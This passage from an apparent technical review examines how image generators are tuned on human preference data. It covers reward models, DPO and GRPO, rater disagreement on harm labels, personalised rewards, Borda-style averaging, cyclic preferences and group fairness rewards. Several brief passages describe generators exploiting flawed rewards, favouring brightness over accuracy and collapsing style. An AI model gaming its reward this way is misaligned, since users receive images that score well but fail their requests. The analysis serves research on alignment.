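| Playground 2.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 0.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 0.94 |
| Same, tuned on GenEval | 11.5 | 6.6 | 0.96 |
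| Same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 0.94 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 0.96 |

The DanceGRPO version, trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards, hardly changed its style. In about 64% of cases, the image it made for the unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than its plain image did. It also drew happy faces more reliably than FLUX.1-dev, but angry, frightened or sad ones much less reliably.

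Other tuned models did less damage. Playground 2.5, a version of SDXL tuned for looks, made more attractive images than SDXL for both kinds of prompt, and the gap between the two kinds stayed the same. However, it followed the unconventional prompts less often. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore nearly halved the gap, but the team found no significant drop in how often the model's second image fitted the unconventional prompt better than its first. Tuning the same generator on GenEval's object counts and positions barely affected style. The harm therefore seems to depend on the reward and how strongly developers optimize for it, rather than on preference tuning in general.

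The most useful comparison is with Nano Banana, Google's closed image model. Its plain images scored about the same as those from FLUX.1-dev, but it moved much further from that style on request. This shows that a model can reach those scores and stay flexible, but not which technique preserves flexibility, because Google's training method isn't public.

### Is a popular default good enough?

Most people who type "a dog on a beach" want an attractive picture. A popular default saves them from describing good lighting each time, and the votes for the tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2.0 suggest that many users like the result. A developer might add that blur and ugly colours are usually faults, and that a reward which tolerated them would make pictures worse for users who don't want them.

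Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general taste when the user hasn't said otherwise, but they object when it does so against an explicit request. If a user asks for a bleak, grainy photograph, a cheerful, clean one is a wrong answer, whatever most people would prefer. They think a lack of clarity is the only effect in their prompts that might count as a technical fault, and even blur can be deliberate. They also worry about "reversed alignment", where users who repeatedly get polished images adjust their own taste to match the model's output.

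Their answer on explicit requests is convincing, because Nano Banana's results show that a model can follow such requests without spoiling its default output. The evidence for reversed alignment is much weaker, since the study didn't follow any users over time. The argument also doesn't settle what a generator should do when a prompt leaves something unspecified. The prompt "a doctor", for example, doesn't specify race or gender, so following it more carefully won't determine whom to draw.

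### Disagreement about harm

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people agree on safety labels, which might seem easier to agree on than taste. They built DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings from 637 people, recruiting roughly equal numbers from 30 groups that combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images, each shown with its prompt, on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. The dataset covers 1,000 images, each rated by people from 20 to 30 of the groups.

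Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would be higher for ordinary images, because the team chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

Differences between broad groups were real but small. When a woman and a man rated the same image for harm to themselves, the woman gave the higher score with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When people judged harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity.

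Grouping raters by both race and age revealed more than grouping them by either alone. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other 39% more than with people outside their group. The figure was 12% for all Black raters and 4% for everyone aged 18 to 27, though the 4% wasn't statistically significant. A developer who balanced a panel on age alone would have missed the higher agreement among young Black raters.

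To test how this affects an ordinary labelling job, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each panel's scores. Of the 450 deliberately contentious images about bias or stereotypes, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each reliably flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the other panel passed. Trained policy raters and two automatic safety classifiers also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters considered harmful. The policy raters and one classifier, LlavaGuard, did better on violent and sexual images, while the other classifier, ShieldGemma, did better only on sexual images.

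The make-up of a panel changes some safety labels, especially for stereotypes, but most of the disagreement is between individuals rather than between groups. A more varied panel will catch more problems, but it won't produce labels that everyone accepts.

### Separate scores for groups

A developer could keep a separate score for each group of raters instead of merging all ratings into one score. The developer could then see when an image is acceptable to most groups but offensive to one, and decide what to do about it.

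Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small Gemma model to rate each image as a member of a given group would. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with that group's own ratings, compared with 0.02 when the prompt mentioned no group. Adding example ratings did not help. A correlation of 0.23 is too low for the model to stand in for the group. The team also did not report a control with the wrong group in the prompt, so the improvement might have come from naming any group at all.

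A score trained on a group's real choices would probably do better. But people within a group also differ, as the DIVE results show, and some developers have modeled individual preferences instead.

### Scores for individuals

A general-purpose score can predict a crowd's choices well but an individual's badly. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Model* (2025) grouped Pick-a-Pic's choices by user and tested whether a score could pick out the one image a person had liked from several they had disliked. General-purpose scores did poorly, and a model that was also given some of the user's earlier choices did better.

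*Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces PPD, a method that trains a generator to follow individual users' preferences. First, a vision-language model analyzes four pairs of images that a user has judged and writes a profile of the user's taste. PPD uses the model's internal representation at the end of that profile as a vector describing the user. It then fine-tunes the generator on preference pairs, giving it both the prompt and this vector as input. If one user prefers the muted image in a pair and another prefers the vivid one, ordinary DPO pushes the same weights in opposite directions, but a generator that also receives the user vectors can learn both preferences.

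For new users with only a few examples, PPD's images beat those from Stable Cascade, another generator, 76% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o rather than the users themselves. PPD could have won by making generally better images as well as by matching each person's taste, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

*PIPE* describes a user with a few numbers instead of a written profile. It assumes that there are K basic types of user, each with its own reward, and that everyone is a mixture of them:

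reward for user u = λ₁ · r₁ + λ₂ · r₂ + … + λ_K · r_K

If one type gives an image 2 points for vivid colour and another gives it −1, a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would score it 1.4, and a user with the weights reversed would score it −0.4. The weights come from logistic regression on the user's past choices, and Diffusion-DPO trains the generator to respond to them. The resulting images won 66.2% of comparisons with the original SDXL. Plain Diffusion-DPO, which uses no personal information, won about 70% of votes against the same model in 2023. The judges and prompts probably differed, so these results don't show whether personalisation helps or hurts.

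A fairer test would have users choose between their own version and one made for somebody else, without knowing which is which. A general improvement in image quality would then not favor either version.

Learning a personal score also requires data from that person. *Personalize at Test Time* fitted its rewards to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users who had made the most choices, and kept 50 choices from each for testing. Most people who use a generator will never supply that many. *Premier* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by learning vectors for known users and representing a new user as a combination of those vectors, but someone whose taste resembles nobody's in the training data would still get a poor match. It also argues that large multimodal models overlook fine distinctions as a user's history grows, which would limit methods like PPD.

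*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the decision until the image is made, since different prompts and users may need a different balance of rewards. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps one generator for everybody but softens its training labels. It multiplies the gap in the DPO loss by a number proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the estimated chance that a person prefers the winning image. A pair with p = 0.9 counts at 0.8 of full strength, and a pair with p = 0.5 has no effect. But p comes from PickScore rather than individual raters, so the method can't distinguish a pair that nobody cares about from one that divides people sharply.

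### A default with a point of view

FLUX.1 Krea takes the opposite approach to personalisation. According to Guo and colleagues, the Krea team tuned it to their own taste to avoid the glossy look of AI images. The team argued that averaging many people's preferences produces a compromise that satisfies none of them.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, Krea was the most flexible of the four FLUX models. Its plain images scored almost the same on HPSv3 as FLUX.1-dev's. When the prompt asked for something unconventional, Krea's score fell by 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1-dev and 1.1 for the DanceGRPO version. Krea also drew angry faces more reliably than either of those models.

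Something other than the opinionated tuning may explain Krea's result. Krea started from a raw version of FLUX that had not been through the usual preference tuning, and Guo and colleagues suggest that this, or light later tuning, could be the cause. Tuning two copies of the same raw model, one on the team's taste and the other on a general score, would separate these explanations.

Even if the approach works, it replaces the taste of a few dozen paid raters with that of a few designers. But it does make clear whose taste that is, and users who dislike it can choose another model, unless other developers have all trained on the same few public scores.

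## What can preferences specify about a model's objective?

People's choices between images would only partly specify a generator's objective, even if everyone agreed on whose taste it should follow. The choices show how the images for one prompt rank, but not whether any of them is acceptable, why the winner won, or what mix of images the generator should make over many requests.

### What comparisons can fix

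The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from scores, but the formula also works backwards:

r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the share of people who prefer A. A share of 73% means a gap of 1, and 88% means a gap of 2. Gaps add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, even if nobody has compared A with C. With enough choices, developers can recover every gap for a prompt, as long as a chain of comparisons links the images. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare an image from one pair with an image from the other, the gap between the pairs stays unknown.

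Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons would reveal about a reward. They studied decisions that unfold over many steps, and judging one finished image is a simple special case. Surprisingly, they found that raters who make mistakes reveal more about the reward than raters who never do.

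Suppose every rater always picks A over B and B over C. Scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 for A, B and C fit these choices, as do scores of 2, 0.1 and 0. If the reference model makes the three images equally often and β is 1, A's share after training is 57% with the first set of scores and 78% with the second. The order alone also doesn't determine whether a generator that always makes B is better than one that makes A half the time and C half the time. The mixture averages 1 with both sets, while B scores 1.5 with the first and 0.1 with the second.

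Under the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the worse image more often when the two are close in quality, so the rate of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on unlimited data and on raters making errors in exactly the assumed pattern. Real raters' errors don't follow that pattern exactly. Suppose 90% of attentive raters prefer image A to image B, which gives a gap of 2.2. If raters guess on a fifth of the pairs, the share falls to 82% and the estimated gap to 1.5, even though their preferences haven't changed.

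The gap between two images' scores measures how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much they care. A small speck that nearly everyone spots in a side-by-side comparison can produce a larger gap than a serious flaw that half the raters miss. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people also err systematically, because the framing of a question or an earlier example can sway their choices. Learning the errors together with the preferences doesn't fully solve this. The paper cites a proof that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that a person always picks what they like least.

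In practice, preference data also covers only some of the images a generator can produce. Skalse and colleagues note that when a learned reward is applied to situations very different from those in its training data, its output depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. Fine-tuning creates such situations because it moves the generator towards images that were rare or absent among those raters judged.

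### No absolute standard

Suppose a user asks for a clock showing twenty past four. One image shows a clean clock at ten past ten, and the other shows a melted dial with no readable time. If 88% of raters prefer the clean clock, its score under the Bradley–Terry model is about 2 points higher than the other image's. The scores could be 2 and 0, 12 and 10, or −3 and −5. Training makes the clean clock more common even though it shows the wrong time. DPO doesn't determine the overall level of the scores either, because a constant added to both cancels out of its loss.

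Raters could set the absolute level of the scores if they were allowed to reject both images. Developers can treat "no image" as a third option with a score of 0, so that the chance of accepting an image with score r is 1 / (1 + exp(−r)). If 30% of raters would accept the clean clock, its score is log(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85, and the melted one, which is 2 points lower, scores −2.85. A score of 0 means that half the raters would accept the image, which gives developers a reference point for setting a threshold.

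Absolute labels, such as the likes and dislikes in Diffusion-KTO, depend on how strict each rater is, but comparisons don't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided each contains information the other lacks. Ratings and comparisons meet this condition when raters differ in strictness.

An absolute score is useful in training only if the method uses the score's actual value, not just how it compares with other scores. GRPO judges each image only against its group, so in a group of 24 unacceptable images of clocks, it still reinforces the least bad ones. A developer may want this early in training, when the generator has nothing better to learn from, but still needs the absolute score to decide whether to keep the group and, later, whether to release the finished model.

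### No reasons

Suppose that in every training pair, the winner is one unit brighter and one unit more accurate than the loser, and that raters choose it 73% of the time. A simple reward might be

r = a · brightness + b · accuracy

The data determine only the sum a + b, which equals 1. The table shows four rewards that fit the training pairs equally well, and what each predicts for a choice between a bright, inaccurate image and a dull, accurate one.

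| Weight on brightness (a) | Weight on accuracy (b) | Winner chosen in training pairs | Bright, inaccurate image chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | −2 | 73% | 99% |

The last reward penalises accuracy, but adding more pairs of this kind would never reveal the problem. Fine-tuning would reveal it, because brightness is usually easier to increase than accuracy, so the generator would soon make images that are bright but inaccurate. Real datasets are less extreme, but the properties people like often occur together in good images, so the reward model has little basis for separating them.

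Most reward models for images are meant to measure both visual appeal and agreement with the prompt. Guo and colleagues note that it is still unclear how these models weigh the two when they conflict. Their prompts for deliberately unattractive images create this conflict, and so exposed a bias in HPSv3 that ordinary test pairs do not reveal.

The direct remedy is to collect pairs that differ in only one property. If two images are equally accurate and 55% of raters prefer the brighter one, then a = 0.2, and the earlier pairs give b = 0.8. AlignGuard's matched safe and unsafe scenes and ColorFLUX's faded copies of photographs work similarly. But developers can build such pairs only for properties they think of, and a new generator may exploit one that nobody has isolated.

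### Averaging people who disagree

A single score per image also has to combine the preferences of raters who disagree. Suppose 60% of raters rank three images A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A 60% majority prefers A to each of the other images, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairwise comparisons ranks B first.

| Comparison | Actual choices | Fitted model's prediction |
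|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. No set of three scores can match all three percentages, so the fit instead matches each image's average win rate, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. If the reference model generates the three images equally often, KL-penalised training with β = 0.1 would raise B to about 95% of the output, even though most people prefer A to B.

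Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, every pair compared equally often and a flexible enough model, the fitted scores rank the options by average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Developers also use it explicitly, though not by name, when they average the ranks that several reward models give an image.

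B is a defensible winner. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters put A last, and many committees would choose B as a compromise. But the developers may never have decided between compromise and majority rule, since the loss function determines which one they get.

The result also depends on which images the developers include. Without C, which nobody ranks first, the model would put A ahead of B by 0.41. The mix of raters matters too, because A comes first on average win rate only if more than two thirds of raters favour it. Guo and colleagues report that 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, so a taste more common among older people would have had little weight in that average.

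Choices also don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the larger group values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the smaller group values B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. The average value is 6.0 for A and 9.4 for B. Now suppose the larger group values B at only 1, and the smaller group values C at 9.9 and A at 9. Each group's ranking is the same, but the averages are now 9.6 for A and 4.6 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from such comparisons, no matter how many there are.

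They also show that an image's Borda count equals the average percentile at which raters would place it among all the images. A rater can do no more against an image than rank it last, whether they find it dull or deeply insulting. This stops a few people with extreme tastes from controlling the result, but it also limits the influence of a group that an image seriously offends. That is a concern for stereotypes like those Rastogi and colleagues' raters disagreed about.

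Random disagreement between raters is less of a problem. If raters' deviations from an image's average value follow the same distribution for every image and are independent between images, the fitted scores rank the images by average value. Careless clicking roughly meets these conditions, but a split between two groups with opposite tastes does not.

Borda counts also give voters a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, putting A in first place. Hired raters have little to gain from this, but some voters on a public site that uses votes for training might benefit.

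### When the labels follow different rules

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. HPSv3's training data included choices by people who had to put image quality first and choices by Pick-a-Pic users who picked what they wanted. These two rules can lead to opposite choices for the same pair, and the image and prompt don't show which rule the rater followed.

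The team tested the effect on chatbot answers, using a dataset in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole set. They then gave the models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
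|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |
| Both, cautious score | 13% | 66% |

The last row comes from their proposed remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. The range should be wide if people following different rules would disagree about the answer. The team judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so an answer that some raters would strongly reject got a low score. In another version of the model, the harmful answer won 20% of the time, so the size of the benefit depends on the design.

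The predicted ranges can also show that hidden context exists. The answer itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture.

These experiments used text, so the method would still need testing on images. HPSv3 already predicts a spread for each score, so a cautious version would be simple to try. It might reduce the number of images that offend a minority, but it would also penalise any style that divides people, which could make a generator blander.

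### Preferences that run in a circle

A single score can represent preferences only if they form a consistent order, so that if A is preferred to B and B to C, A is also preferred to C. A rater who compares images on composition, colour and prompt match, and picks whichever is better on two of the three, can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single score can reproduce all three of those choices.

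| Image | Composition | Colour | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A rater can prefer image A to B, B to C and C to A. A group can have the same cyclic preferences even when each member is consistent. If a third of raters rank the images A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three images the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

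*Towards General Preference Alignment* tries to do without a single score. Its method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization (Diff.-NPO), treats training as a game between two generators. Each tries to win as many comparisons as possible against the other, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its output alone. (An unrelated method from 2025, Diffusion-NPO, uses "negative preference optimization".)

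In the group example, always making A is a poor strategy, because a generator that always makes C would beat it two thirds of the time. Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium is to make all three images equally often, which no opponent can beat more than half the time. The image that training favours also depends on what the generator currently makes. If it makes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C wins 62% of comparisons with its current output, A wins 50% and B wins 38%, so training moves it towards C.

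This approach gives a different result for the earlier 60–40 split. A beats both alternatives, so the equilibrium without a penalty is to always generate A, even though 40% of people like it least. Giving up the single score replaces the Borda compromise with majority rule, but doesn't show which is fairer.

In practice, each round uses the same kind of fresh pairs as online DPO, with five automatic scorers ranking eight images per prompt. The ideal next generator has the form

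p_next(x) ∝ p₀(x)^γ · p_now(x)^(1 − γ) · exp(w(x) / η)

Here w(x) is the chance that x beats an image from the current generator, and η limits how far one round can move the generator. The number γ sets how strongly the method anchors the new generator to the original reference model rather than to the current generator. With γ = 1, the training loss becomes ordinary online DPO, and with γ = 0, the generator competes only with itself.

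The table gives the average win rates over the original model across the same five scorers.

| Generator and test prompts | DPO with fresh pairs | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PartiPrompts | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| SDXL, PartiPrompts | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | 75.2% | 77.3% |

Diff.-NPO leads in every row, but these results are poor evidence that modelling circular preferences helps. An average rank puts the eight images in a single order, so the labels for a batch can't be circular. The gain more likely comes from updating the anchor. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score was 0.69 with γ = 1, 0.89 with γ = 1/2 and 0.81 with γ = 1/9. No human raters checked the results, and on PartiPrompts the tuned SDXL had a higher CLIP score than the original only 46% of the time,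 so its images may match their prompts less well.

A proper test would need human labels that can contain cycles, such as a rater preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Many datasets rule these out because raters have to sort four images into a single order.

### What no single image can show

A reward that scores each image separately can't favor a balanced collection. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) states the usual objective as the average of r(image, prompt) over all prompts and generated images. If two kinds of image have the same score, this average is the same whether the model generates a 50–50 mix, a 90–10 mix or only one kind. If one kind scores even slightly higher, the average is highest when the model generates only that kind.

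Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women for "a doctor", and the reward is 1 higher for the images of men. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the ratio of men to women by exp(1 / 0.5) = 7.39, giving about 88% men and 12% women. The KL penalty limits how far training moves the split from the reference model's, whether that split is even or 90–10.

A developer could try to fix a skew by adding a bonus to each image of the rarer kind. Turning a 90–10 split into 50–50 at β = 0.5 takes a bonus of 0.5 · log 9, or 1.10. The same bonus would make a generator with an 80–20 split overshoot to 31–69. The right bonus depends on the reference model and on β, so it doesn't measure image quality.

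The alternative in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* is a fairness reward for a group of images rather than for each one. The arithmetic of a simple group reward shows why this can work. Let p be the generator's chance of drawing a woman, and charge each group of n images the squared difference between its share of women and one half. If the images are independent, the expected charge is

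(p − ½)² + p · (1 − p) / n

For a group of one, this penalty equals ¼ whatever p is, so it does not push the generator towards balance. For a group of eight, the penalty is 0.158 at p = 0.12 and 0.031 at p = 0.5. The pressure towards balance grows with group size and disappears when p reaches one half, whereas the pressure from a per-image bonus continues past that point.

The signal is noisy, because even a balanced generator would produce exactly four men and four women in only 27% of groups of eight. The developer also has to choose the target share and rely on a classifier to sort the people in the images by gender. Guo and colleagues observe that work on fairness usually assumes each group should have an equal share, and that style has no comparable target. For example, nobody can say what percentage of landscapes should be gloomy.

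People could also judge sets of images. In 2023, Lee and colleagues had raters compare sets from the old and new models, but only to evaluate the result. If developers collected comparisons of sets for training, the Bradley–Terry model could score a set as easily as a single image. The limit therefore comes from what developers ask raters to compare, not from preference learning itself. Each choice would take longer, though, and raters would still struggle to notice a moderate skew in a small set.

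### Has the generator acquired values?

A reward that fits a model's behaviour is very weak evidence that the model pursues that reward. Any tuned generator is optimal for its own implicit reward, the quantity behind DPO, however it was tuned. If a developer trained a generator on underexposed photographs by mistake, its implicit reward would favour darkness, but nobody would conclude that the generator cared about darkness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that describing an AI system as maximising some utility gives only weak information about what it will do. Developers often call a tuned generator "aligned with human preferences", which can suggest that it now values what people value, but the mathematics does not show this.

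An ordinary image generator also does little that we would need values to explain. It runs a set number of denoising steps and stops. It doesn't query the reward model, check whether the picture turned out well or try another approach if it didn't. Training can change its behaviour in general ways, as with the spatial relations that Zhang and Liu studied, but we can fully describe this evidence as a change in which images the generator makes for which prompts.

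It is also debatable how well the training data represent the values of the people who supplied them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human values as preferences, preferences as a score, and alignment as maximising that score. In their view, people form preferences from reasons and values, such as whether a picture is dignified, honest or cruel. A choice records the outcome of that reasoning but not the concepts used in it.

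Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. Suppose a family choosing between a warm portrait and a stark one for a memorial can't say that either is better. A single score would treat this as a tie. But if the portraits were tied, slightly better lighting in the warm one should decide the matter, and it may not, because the family finds them hard to compare rather than equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using several scores, or a range instead of a single number, so that a model can leave some pairs unranked.

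Preferences also change with the setting and over time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interaction with AI systems, so satisfying those preferences is an inadequate goal. A generator's win rate can rise because its images improve or because users get used to its style, and the votes look the same in both cases. Guo and colleagues describe a version of this worry as reversed alignment. They also borrow the philosopher Nguyen's notion of value capture, in which a simple measure, such as a step count, gradually replaces the richer goal it was meant to track, such as health. A leaderboard score could similarly replace a developer's idea of a good picture. Both concerns are plausible, but testing them would require following users' tastes over time and comparing them with those of people who hadn't used the generator.

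### Preferences as evidence for a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They discuss AI in general, but the role matters for images too. For example, the right standards for colourising an old photograph depend on whether it is for a family album or an archive.

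Preference data can still have a place in this view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing the better-lit product photograph is probably such a task. They also distinguish an overall preference from a judgement about a particular standard, and criticise current methods for mixing the two. An archive could ask raters which restoration is less likely to mislead a visitor, rather than which they like more. The answers would have the same form as other preference pairs, but they would be evidence about an openly chosen standard.

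People's choices also reveal faults that nobody thought to write down, such as a cup whose handle grows out of a book. Ban and colleagues found that their content checklist and preference reward worked much better together than either did alone, which supports using both kinds of signal.

Written rules offer several things that comparisons lack. A rule such as "no unrequested text" sets a standard that both images in a pair can fail. It specifies the fault, so a developer can tell whether an image failed because of its lettering or its lighting. A rule can apply only to certain requests, and it can take priority over visual appeal instead of being averaged with it. It can also cover a whole collection, for example by requiring that men and women each make up at least 40% of a hundred pictures of doctors. People can read a rule and dispute it before training starts, which they can't do with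 the weights of a reward model.

Someone still has to write the rules, and a judge that misreads an image will misapply them. Words such as "respectful" and "misleading" need interpretation, and two rules may conflict. Rules also don't specify how much each fault matters to people, so VisionReward fits the weights of its questions to human choices. Like any Bradley–Terry fit, this can't determine how much each of two faults counts if they nearly always appear together in the training images. However, anyone can see which two questions are affected and collect image pairs that differ in only one of the two faults.
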